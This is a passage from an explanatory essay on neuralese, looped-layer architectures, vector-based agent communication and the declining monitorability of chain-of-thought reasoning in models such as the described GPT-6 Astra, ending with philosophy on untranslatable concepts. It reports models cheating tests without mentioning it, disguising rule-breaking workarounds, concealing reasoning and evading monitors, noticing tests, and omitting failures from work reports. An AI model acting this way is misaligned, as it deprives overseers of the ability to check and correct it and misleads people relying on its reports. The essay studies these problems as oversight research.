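More recent designs pass on both vectors and text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, describes one from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer. It writes a token as usual, then mixes the vector for that token with the final vector from the previous pass. A small model built this way wrote shorter reasoning on maths problems with no loss of accuracy, though the difference vanished once the researchers trained it to follow instructions. If the important part of the reasoning went through the vectors, the model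 would retain language in form only, and someone reading its output could easily assume that the ordinary sentences contained all the reasoning.

It is sometimes unclear whether people can read what a model passes between steps. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a stretch of text and revises it over many rounds, whereas most models write one token at a time. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that it is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding ordinary model if people can't read what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times as deep if they can.

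### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth is a more modest change. The model still writes a token at the end of every pass, but during the pass it sends its vectors through some layers more than once. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, gives the example of a four-layer model that runs through layers 2 and 3 three times before going on to layer 4. The full route is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which gives the model a depth of eight.

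The gain is mostly efficiency. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. Raschka explains that this takes about as much computing as 44 separate layers but only about half the memory for the layers themselves. A third run would have improved the model a little more, but its developers decided that the improvement didn't justify the extra computing.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) went much further. Their model has two opening layers, four that it can repeat and two closing ones. They varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 · 32 + 2 = 132 layers. On a common-sense test that asks for the most plausible end to a short description, extra loops stopped helping after about eight. In maths and programming, the model kept improving with more loops, roughly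 as the theory predicts, since those tasks need more steps that build on one another.

Looping a model's layers doesn't give it more room for facts. In a 2025 experiment that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step maths problems. This is one reason not to loop a million times. Astral Codex Ten compares looping to giving a mathematician more time, which helps, though a better-trained mathematician might help more. Extra loops also use computing power that the model could use to write more tokens instead.

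By September 2026 there was better evidence that a little looping helps. A study called SMELT compared looped and ordinary models that used similar amounts of computing and memory, the largest with 54 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It estimated that looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less computing in training to predict text equally well. Developers spend huge sums on training, so they are likely to want that saving. But the looped models got it by running half of their layers twice, which is far less looping than passing a thousand vectors in a row.

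### Agents that share their working memory

When a model reads a text, each layer stores numbers for every token in a cache, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. If one agent sends another a written report, the second has to read it from the beginning and build its own cache. The first agent could send its cache instead.

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, used an even simpler method. They paused one model partway through its layers, merged in an activation vector from another model, and let the first continue. On some tasks this beat exchanging text by as much as 27%, with less than a quarter of the computing. For *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form another model could use. Pairs of models using this method were about 3 to 5 percentage points more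 accurate than when they exchanged text, and at least twice as fast.

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou, Yang and colleagues had teams of agents work this way. Each agent reasoned in vectors and handed its cache to the next, and only the last one wrote an answer. The teams wrote at least 70% fewer tokens than teams that used text, finished about four times as fast and were often more accurate. All the experiments used fairly small open models, but they make a stronger practical case for vectors than Coconut did because the agents saved so much time.

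But the messages are huge. Suppose a model has 50 layers, and each stores 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers per token. A report of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes as text, but its cache is about 205 megabytes. That may be acceptable between machines in one data centre, but not between companies on opposite sides of the world. A different model would also need a converter to use the cache. As with invented codes, the switch would be easiest for copies of one model inside a single company.

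Passing vectors also lets a team of agents do more reasoning that people can't see. If agents exchange readable text, Sheffield and colleagues count the whole team as no deeper than a single pass, because every message makes the reasoning readable again. If 20 agents with a depth of 8,600 pass vectors down a line, the chain is 172,000 steps long. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that if each agent already loops a great deal, switching from text to vectors between agents barely changes the longest chain, so the measure misses that people can no longer read the messages.

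### Would a general move to neuralese pay?

The simplest argument for neuralese is that a model that can reason in vectors can do everything a model that reasons in words can, and can also skip the words when that is more efficient. This is true in principle, but it doesn't show whether anyone can train such a model at a reasonable cost.

Text has its biggest advantage in training. When a transformer learns from a passage of 1,000 tokens, the whole passage is already available, so it can train on all 1,000 predictions at once. If each prediction needed the final vector from the one before, the model would have to make 1,000 passes in a row. Modern chips get their speed from doing many calculations at once, so most of that speed would be wasted. Deeper passes also take longer, and since companies rarely let a training run last more than six months, the model would see fewer examples.

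Reinforcement learning weakens this objection, because the model has to produce its answer one token at a time anyway and training usually scores the answer as a whole. The Aether post says that companies until recently used about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for everything after it, whereas the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 implied roughly equal amounts. As the share used after pretraining grows, it matters less that vectors are awkward to use during pretraining. A company could also pretrain a model on text in the normal way and convert it to use vectors afterwards, as Hao and colleagues did, though nobody had made that work well in a large model by late 2025.

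Recurrent depth mostly avoids the problem because the loops run within each token's own pass. The model can still work on all 1,000 tokens at once, though each token takes more compute. This is probably why looping has spread faster than Coconut.

A model that reasons in English also has a big head start, because people have written down many examples of how to work through a problem, and there is no comparable collection of good vectors. Models also have to produce emails, essays and code, so one that thought in some quite different way would need to translate constantly. These advantages don't prove that English is the best medium for reasoning, and it may just be hard to replace because the first attempts at anything else are worse.

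Words also stop small errors from building up. Suppose a model needs to remember the number 7 for 1,000 steps, and each step makes any error 1% larger. An error in the original vector ends up about 21,000 times larger (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). A model that writes "7" at each step discards the error each time, unless the error is large enough to make it write "8". A vector model might learn to correct itself, but doing so would give up some of the extra capacity that made vectors attractive.

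This is a good argument for using a fixed set of symbols, but the symbols needn't be English. In a 2026 method called abstract chain of thought, developers add tokens with no meaning in any human language to a model's vocabulary. Such a model could keep the protection against small errors while people lost the ability to read its reasoning.

A reader commenting on the Aether post makes a better case for ordinary words. A model can look back over a written solution, find where it went wrong and try again from there, and developers can train it on the corrected version. This may be much harder with a chain of vectors. How people think is weak evidence either way. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but many people can't do a long calculation without writing it down.

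On present evidence a limited amount of looping looks worthwhile, and so does passing caches between copies of the same model. Long reasoning in vectors alone has yet to show an advantage big enough to pay for the trouble of training it. That could change quite quickly if somebody found a cheap way to do it. (Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to keep reasoning readable.)

### Where does text stop being the main medium?

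AI safety researcher Fabien Roger defines what counts as mainly using text in his prediction market, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* The system must do at least a million serial operations to produce an answer, which rules out systems that hardly reason at all. Information must also never go through more than 100,000 of those operations in a row without being put into words or another form people can understand. The words don't have to describe the system's reasoning accurately.

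Roger counts only heavy operations, such as multiplying a vector by a large table of numbers, so his totals are much lower than those of Sheffield and colleagues. In a companion market on an adversarial Turing test, he puts one pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations. A model like that would have to run about 250 passes in a row without writing anything to exceed his limit. The Aether post puts current models at no more than about 500 operations per pass, so it calls Roger's limit too generous and lowers it to 10,000, which would still allow 20 passes.

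The market concerns the first publicly announced AI that makes AI progress thirty times faster than it would be for people with 2020-level AI. In December 2025 traders gave a 47% chance that this AI would mainly use text. A separate Manifold market, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, covers whether a leading, widely used model will think in a form people can't follow by the end of 2030. It stood at 70% in February 2026. The two figures don't conflict, because a leading model could switch to neuralese before or after the one that speeds up research. Both markets were small, and both prices predate the news about Astra.

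### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the project. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the paper by Sheffield and colleagues, wrote that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim recounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, responded only by swearing. The project's scenario *AI 2027* had described neuralese as a step towards machines that escape human monitoring.

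OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which came out in 2023. He did not say whether Astra used loops. He also said that monitoring of written reasoning was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

Astral Codex Ten explains why the number might be reassuring. In the four-layer example, looping gives a depth of eight, the same as an eight-layer model, which nobody would have called neuralese. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, a model that has to write something down every 200 layers will still reveal parts of it. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's layer count, but the blog guesses 120. At four heavy operations per layer, that is 480 per pass, so Astra would have at most 960. That is less than a tenth of even the stricter limit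 in the Aether post, so Astra is not close to neuralese by Roger's definition.

Comparing Astra with GPT-4 may understate the increase in depth, though. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra could have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra might be two or three times as deep as those models. Open models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4, so even a doubling would equal years of growth at the usual rate.

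Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but he doubts that they hide its reasoning. Astra still writes out a chain of thought, though it needs fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reach the same accuracy. He thinks that may simply be because it makes fewer mistakes to correct. Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doesn't think anyone is strongly concerned that Sol is much harder to understand as a result. He would worry if loops led models to write fake reasoning more often, but he sees no strong evidence that they do.

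He is right that a shorter text can still be honest, but a monitor can only read what is written, and a model that works more out without writing it down leaves less to read, even if it does so because it is good at the task. OpenAI itself reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the decline comes from loops. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November with Pachocki among its authors, found that models get better at reasoning without writing after some changes of architecture, and also as they get better at predicting text. Pachocki was right that the trend has other causes, but architecture can add to it.

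Some critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow it. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, several experts told Kahn (2026) that OpenAI could make the technique seem normal, and that other companies would copy it and go further. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a similar fear that OpenAI's own later models might loop more if a little looping makes them smarter and cheaper. Adding loops could be very easy, because with a design like that of Geiping and colleagues, an operator can go from 8 loops to 64 without retraining the model. The depth a developer announces at release may therefore not be the depth people use a year later.

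## Is the written reasoning of current models becoming harder to read?

A model's depth limits how much it can work out silently, but researchers have to examine its text to learn how much it writes down and whether a person could follow it. They did a lot of this in 2025 and 2026, mostly at OpenAI, and the results got worse.

A model's written reasoning can be unreadable, incomplete or missing. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts addresses, can't get it to work, and instead makes the program print the answers that the test checks for. Its reasoning might be a jumble of languages and strange words that nobody can follow. It might be a clear set of notes about sorting that never mentions the trick. Or the model might hand over the program without writing any reasoning.

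Researchers measure each failure differently. They test whether text is readable by asking people or other models to follow it, or by counting how many of the words belong to the expected language. To find omissions, they need to know what really happened. For example, they can plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Missing text is the easiest to measure. Researchers can count the tokens, or stop the model from writing any reasoning and see how hard a problem it can still solve.

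### Mixed languages and odd words

An early example of hard-to-read reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek took a model that had only been through pretraining and taught it to reason using only reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples. The training rewarded only correct answers and a fixed layout. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning mixed languages and was often hard to read.

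For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started with some readable examples and added a reward for consistent language. The reward equaled the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. With this reward, the model mixed languages less but did slightly worse on the tasks. DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the result easier to read.

The loss was small, which is encouraging for anyone who wants readable reasoning. But the reward counts words regardless of their meaning, and a paragraph can be entirely in English and still make no sense. In 2025, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and colleagues found reasoning like this in OpenAI's o3. The model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "vantage" where their ordinary meanings didn't fit.

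Training may have given these words a meaning of their own, as it did when "punk" came to stand for "child" in the translation game. Or they may be filler that training never removed because it didn't lower the model's score. Researchers could test this by replacing one of the words with another and checking whether the answer changes. If the words do have private meanings, a patient reader could learn them, though those meanings might not apply to the next model.

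In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak (2025), then a safety researcher at OpenAI, listed drift away from legible English as one of four threats to monitoring. Korbak said that models were already using words in idiosyncratic ways, but that it was unclear how much this interfered with monitoring.

The latest evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes an assessment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. People can generally understand its reasoning, but more of the phrases have no clear meaning. Some of these would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context, as the slang in the simulated towns did.

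The institute looked only at single exchanges, but it also had some early evidence that Astra writes less legibly late in a long task. If that holds up, it matters more than the occasional odd phrase, because an agent has the most chances to go wrong during long tasks, and a supervisor has the most to read. For now, unreadable text looks like the smallest of the three problems.

### How to catch an omission

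Omissions are harder to spot because the text looks fine. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 tests for them. In each test, one model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its reasoning and answers a question about what the first model did. Monitorability here means how well the monitor can predict or detect what the first model does.

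The tests work in one of three ways:

- The researchers change something and see whether the reasoning reveals its effect. For example, they ask a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the model's answer from B to C, the monitor should be able to tell from the reasoning that the hint mattered.
- They choose a task with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that nobody can solve without one of a few theorems. The monitor has to work out which route the model took.
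- They measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict this from the reasoning.

A monitor could catch every case of cheating by accusing the model every time, so the score has to count false alarms too. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on these tests, use a measure that multiplies two shares:

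score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that always accuses the model scores 1 × 0 = 0.

In 2025, most leading reasoning models were easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. In almost every test, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. One exception was a test of whether models tell people what they want to hear, in which the reasoning revealed very little.

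Models that wrote more were easier to monitor, since a longer text has more places for a revealing remark. Developers can adjust how much a model writes, and they can also ask for more text afterwards. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had done anything "sketchy", monitoring improved, especially for models that had written little at first. Most of the improvement came from the new reasoning, because the models revealed less in their replies to the researchers than in what they wrote for themselves.

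Reinforcement learning seemed to do little harm to monitorability. OpenAI tracked it over two of its largest training runs and found that it rose at first and then stayed about the same. Two runs are a small sample, and the company warned that much larger runs might turn out differently.

Model size mattered more. OpenAI trained a family of models, using over a hundred times as much computing to pretrain the largest as the smallest. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can leave more of its reasoning unwritten. OpenAI found it could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned at length. The smaller model was nearly as capable and easier to monitor, but it cost more to run. OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one fit the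 pattern less well.

A company could accept this tax for a system that runs a power station but not for one that suggests recipes. But the tax applies every time somebody uses the model, and a competitor that avoids it can offer faster and cheaper answers.

### When training spoils the reasoning

DeepSeek's reward for consistent language changed its model's written reasoning without making it less informative. Other rewards for the reasoning do make it less informative, because the model can't earn the full reward and still write down what it is doing.

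Suppose training rewards a model for solving a problem and for reasoning in capital letters. The model can do both and still describe every step, so its reasoning is less comfortable to read but just as informative. Now suppose the model can get the best score only by cheating, and training also penalises any mention of cheating. Describing that method honestly would lower its score. The model could stop cheating, but it will often score higher if it keeps cheating and stops mentioning it.

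In 2026 researchers tested whether this distinction could predict the damage before training began. In one task, a model had to track a series of coin flips while a second reward encouraged shorter reasoning. The model switched to abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. In this task and a coding task, monitorability collapsed when the two rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. A reward for correct steps could even help, because the model then had to write down reasoning that led to the right answer.

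Rewards that conflicted were also harder to train on. Models seem to have a tendency to write out the steps they use, which takes a lot of pressure to overcome. This may explain why some earlier experiments found damage and others didn't. It also means a company could check a planned reward for conflicts before spending months on a training run.

That only helps with rewards the company knows it is using. OpenAI once graded its models' written reasoning by accident during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group, examined that conclusion in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Its reviewer found that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic has made the same mistake, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz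 in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). The mistake is probably easy to make, because these companies run very many training tasks and a single misplaced grader is enough to cause it.

### Astra writes less down

OpenAI repeated its monitorability tests on Astra, with Sol as the monitor. Astra did worse than Sol, mostly because it wrote so little. At the same medium effort setting, its reasoning was much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. What it did write often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared longer pieces of reasoning of the same length.

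In two tests it stayed open. One of them used health questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent case for them. (People do this all the time, usually without noticing.)

Astra's wording sometimes made rule-breaking harder to notice. In coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule, Sol tended to write plainly that it was getting round the rule, while Astra more often described the same workaround as an ordinary way of organising the code. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, and part of the gap on these tasks came from how the monitor judged borderline cases. But a supervisor who skimmed Astra's description could easily approve the workaround.

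Astra can write less because it can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave models competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. It estimated that Sol could solve half of the problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra half of those that would take 30.9 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. Understanding AI mentions another test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

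This weakens the argument that a model has to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult. That is still true of hard enough tasks, but models can now do much more without it, including working out plans that would take a person half an hour.

Astra's reasoning can still be revealing. Apollo Research found that it included remarks about being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's good behaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere, which nobody could have concluded from the behaviour alone. Astra isn't necessarily more open than GPT-5.5, though, since it may suspect a test more often.

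Supervisors can also watch what a model does. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, and if a model deletes a database, supervisors can see that whatever the model writes. Actions are less useful for working out why something happened. If a model does poor work on a safety project, its actions may not show whether it made an honest mistake or didn't try. Astra was still generally harder to monitor than Sol when OpenAI's monitors could see everything. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at concealing its reasoning when told to, though not when the task needed a lot of written reasoning.

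The company released the model anyway, because its other tests suggested that Astra was better behaved. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Mowshowitz objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading the model's reasoning. If a model writes less, a monitor has less to flag, and the model can look better than it is. This doesn't affect tests that directly check what the model did, but it is a fair reason to put less trust than before in tests that rely on its reasoning.

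People outside the company have even less information, because OpenAI normally gives them only summaries of the reasoning. This is already a small case of mediated retention. When the UK AI Security Institute used the same service as ordinary customers, up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. That could be a fault that OpenAI can fix. Until it does, an outside investigator could have trouble following Astra's reasoning even where the reasoning itself is clear.

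### Why is it happening?

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". This matters because he also called such monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether its safety training works in new situations.

The bet rested on leaving the reasoning alone. If training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad ideas out of its reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly so that nobody would come under pressure to make it look presentable. (It also wanted to stop competitors from training their models on it.)

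Pachocki gives three causes for the decline. The first is that reasoning now mixes with communication. When o1-preview worked on a problem, it wrote its reasoning and then an answer, so OpenAI could supervise the answer without supervising the reasoning. A modern agent might reason, write to a colleague, use a tool, read a reply from another AI and then reason again. OpenAI has to supervise the messages because they can do harm, and the effects of that supervision can spread to the reasoning.

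Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it. Better pretraining has made them much more capable before they write anything, as the half-hour maths problems suggest.

Supervising a model's messages could teach it to leave things out of its reasoning, even if nobody ever grades that reasoning. As a model gets better at shaping its own reasoning, what it writes becomes less trustworthy. With better pretraining, it also needs to write less. A company might fix the omissions by separating messages from reasoning more carefully, but it is unlikely to give up better pretraining.

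Korbak, who spent weeks at OpenAI looking for the cause, attributed it mostly to rising capability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'* reports his view that Astra became harder to monitor because it was more intelligent, not because its architecture had changed. He also ruled out direct training on the reasoning. His evidence was that, across several generations, models' control over their written reasoning rose along with their ability to do without it. He said he was "deeply worried" and that OpenAI had no good substitute for this kind of monitoring. OpenAI fired him about a month later, and he and the company disagree about why.

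Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains a good part of the decline but thinks something else must have changed. He would have expected Astra, based on the earlier trend and its general ability, to solve five-to-nine-minute maths problems without writing out its reasoning, not 30.9-minute ones. OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, but Astra's control grew during training. He suggests that recurrent depth may have contributed more than OpenAI believes, or that OpenAI may have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning.

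His first argument depends heavily on a number that may be inflated. His second is stronger, because OpenAI reports the reversal and is still looking for the cause. Inc. Russia (2026), a business news site, reports that OpenAI's research on models from GPT-5 to Astra links the decline to training methods and efforts to reduce computation, as well as architecture.

Capability is hard to separate from the other causes. Developers change the architecture and training to make models more capable, so a change that lets a model do more in each pass will show up as a gain in capability. Korbak may be right that Astra's loops did little by themselves, but the choices that made Astra more capable could still have made it harder to monitor.

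The answer matters for what happens next. If a stray reward did the damage, OpenAI can remove it and train again. If Korbak is right, every better model will be harder to monitor unless someone actively works against the trend. Mowshowitz says that everyone should therefore hope OpenAI is wrong about the cause. OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the change, and it is also working on monitors that read activations directly and on training models to confess. (It has promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond some limit, which it hasn't specified.)

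### Newer models and what users see

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows no sign of a reversal. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, quotes the company's finding that in some tests the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitors that also had access to its actions could still catch it in certain tests of sabotage and escape. It is only one successor, and it came too soon to show whether OpenAI's attempted fixes will work.

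These findings concern the text that models write for themselves. The same models still write fluently to users, and OpenAI's tests give no sign that they are losing the ability to explain things in plain language. Their answers can be more open than their reasoning. For example, in the health questions where Astra's reasoning hid the influence of the patient's opinion, its final answers acknowledged that influence more often than Sol's did.

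So the woman who wanted a van might still get a clear and accurate letter from the bank, but the loan officer would find it harder to confirm that the letter gave the real reason.

Fluent answers can leave things out too. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. If an agent says that it has moved a company's customer records to a new system but doesn't mention that 300 of them failed to copy, the report may be easy to read and still leave the company unaware of the problem until one of those customers calls.

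## Could a human mind in principle understand what a far more capable machine has to say?

Suppose an AI system reported everything it knew, honestly and in good English. People might still fail to understand it, for one of two reasons.

The explanation might be too long for a person to finish in a lifetime, even if they could understand every step. A reader who checks one simple step every two seconds for 16 hours a day will get through about 630 million steps in 60 years. An ordinary laptop can do that many operations in about a second.

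An explanation might also depend on a concept that people can't form. A dog can learn that its owner comes home at six, but it will never understand what a mortgage is, however long anyone spends explaining. More time and a team of colleagues would help people follow a long explanation, but not one that required a concept they couldn't form.

### Would we recognise a language we couldn't translate?

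In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can make no sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable into ours. Noises count as speech only if whoever makes them has beliefs and means to express them. But it is hard to see how anyone could credit a speaker with a belief as exact as "perseverance keeps honour bright" without being able to translate the speaker's words. So any evidence that the noises can't be interpreted is also evidence that they aren't speech.

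Davidson admitted that this was too quick, because it comes close to making translation part of the definition of a language. He therefore considered whether a language might be anything that organises the world, or anything that fits the facts. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things, and so starts to look a lot like ours. To fit all the facts is just to be true, so the second test would be whether the speakers' sentences are largely true but untranslatable. He thought we have no grasp of truth in a foreign language apart from translation. For example, we explain when "Schnee ist weiss" is true by saying, in a language we know, that it is true if and only if snow is white.

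Davidson also imagined a chain of translators in which people can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but people can't translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. They might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian.

This is a good reason not to call something a language without evidence, but machines could provide another kind of evidence. Suppose two machines exchange signals while building a bridge from opposite banks, and the halves meet in the middle. If an engineer scrambles the signals and the halves no longer meet, the signals must have carried information, though nobody has translated them. Davidson could reply, perhaps rightly, that this is mere signalling and not a language, but the engineer still couldn't read the signals.

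Davidson did allow that translation can fail in places, as long as most of it succeeds. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat, you will probably conclude he uses the word differently. You can work this out only because you assume he sees roughly what you see. Davidson called this charity, and held that we can't understand other people at all unless we take them to be right about most things.

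Charity may mislead a listener when the speaker knows much more, because the listener interprets the speaker's sentences as things the listener already believes. A doctor in 1800, told that tiny living things cause fever, might have taken "tiny living things" to mean "bad air". That interpretation would have made the speaker right by the standards of 1800, but the doctor would have missed the discovery.

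The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that this kind of argument makes what exists depend on what human minds can conceive. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine, and so never grasp some truths that other people can. If one of them argued that nothing could lie beyond their concepts, they would be wrong, and we could be wrong in the same way about beings cleverer than us.

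*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, an essay on the dispute, suggests a way to accept part of both views. A nine-year-old may know all the words in "space is curved" and still be unable to grasp the truth it states. Similarly, there may be truths that English can express but no English speaker can understand. A machine could then tell us such a truth in English, and we still wouldn't understand it.

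Nagel's example shows that such truths are possible, but not how many there are or whether a machine would ever need one to explain what it was doing.

### Ideas that any mind might need

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that even aliens would share enough ideas with us to hold a conversation, if they wanted to. His main reason was that every problem solver has limited time, space and materials.

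A scene with 50 features, each present or absent, has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) possible combinations. A mind that treated each combination as new would hardly ever see the same thing twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. To learn, a mind has to group features into objects. Better hardware barely changes this, because a machine with a thousand times the memory could store every combination for only ten more features.

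Minsky also argued that some simple ideas have no close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines, imaginary computers that follow a short table of rules. Most of them stopped, erased their data or got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all did a form of counting, in which they kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer. He concluded that any mind that searches through simple processes will find the same arithmetic we did.

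Arithmetic is also very hard to change slightly. If you remove the number 4 and decide that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once you have repaired everything else, you have only renamed the old numbers.

A few thousand tiny machines provide little evidence about minds, and Minsky called his own arguments very weak. They are least convincing for complicated ideas, which is where people would most need them. Such ideas can vary in many ways, so two minds that agree about counting may still think quite differently about illness or trade. Minsky conceded that communication might be impossible with beings far more evolved than us, except perhaps about how they keep track of space and time.

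*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how advanced AI might see the world, argues that a more advanced system probably won't find a much better concept of a dog, since the features people use to recognise dogs may already be the best ones. It could find much better theories, though. People have replaced most of ancient Greek physics, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed since then. The essay also predicts that machines will invent concepts for special purposes, as people invented the pawn for chess, and machines might take up many activities that have no human equivalent.

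This division seems sensible. It would mean that people could still talk to a very capable machine about dogs, bridges and bills long after they could no longer understand its physics. But the machine might need that physics to explain why it had built a bridge in a certain way.

### When the explanation is too long

A system can be hard to follow even if it uses no strange concepts. Wolfram often uses the example of a cellular automaton. In a simple kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule therefore covers just eight cases, and a child could learn it in a few minutes, yet some of these rules produce extremely complicated patterns. Wolfram argues that in many such systems, the only way to find out what will happen is to go through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility.

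Wolfram expects the same of AI. A programmer who writes software line by line knows what each line is for, but AI developers find programs by training or by searching through many possibilities. He writes that the results "have no reason to be understandable by humans".

This argument is mostly about length. Anyone can follow each step of the automaton, but there are too many steps to follow them all. People may understand part of a program even if nobody designed it to be understood. Wolfram compares such programs to nature, where people have made progress by finding the parts they can understand and using those. A sailor can't follow every molecule in the wind but can still learn which way it will blow. Developers also select programs that do well at human tasks, rather than picking them at random, and usually train them to answer in readable prose.

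Better notation can also shorten an explanation, and some of what looks incomprehensible may just be in the wrong notation. Wolfram points out that even a fairly simple algorithm reads like a legal contract when written out in English, whereas a few lines of code can make it clear.

The physicist David Deutsch is much more optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. The idea resembles universality in computing, where a laptop with enough time and memory can run any program that a supercomputer can. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, people can likewise reach any explanation by making guesses and criticising them, or by building instruments and computers to help. If Deutsch is right, people will be able to learn any concept that machines have, and the only obstacle will be the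 length of an explanation.

*David Deutsch's worldview*, a set of notes on his ideas, gives one argument that a human mind could in principle understand what such a machine has to say. If something couldn't be explained, there would have to be an explanation of why not. But explaining why something can't be explained doesn't necessarily explain the thing itself. For example, a cryptographer can explain why nobody will ever read a message whose key has been lost, and still not know what the message was.

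*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger objection. A child in kindergarten could learn the basic operations of logic, and so could in principle carry out any computation, without knowing what it was for. Someone who worked through a machine's reasoning with pencil and paper could be in the same position. Universality in computing therefore shows only that people can carry out the steps. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can invent whatever concept would make sense of those steps. They have often invented such concepts, including genes and magnetic fields, but past success can't prove that they always will.

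### When the concept is missing

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores what would happen if humans couldn't understand what a far more capable machine has to say. He imagines that ants have somehow made people serve them. The ants have to specify what they want using only the concepts an ant has.

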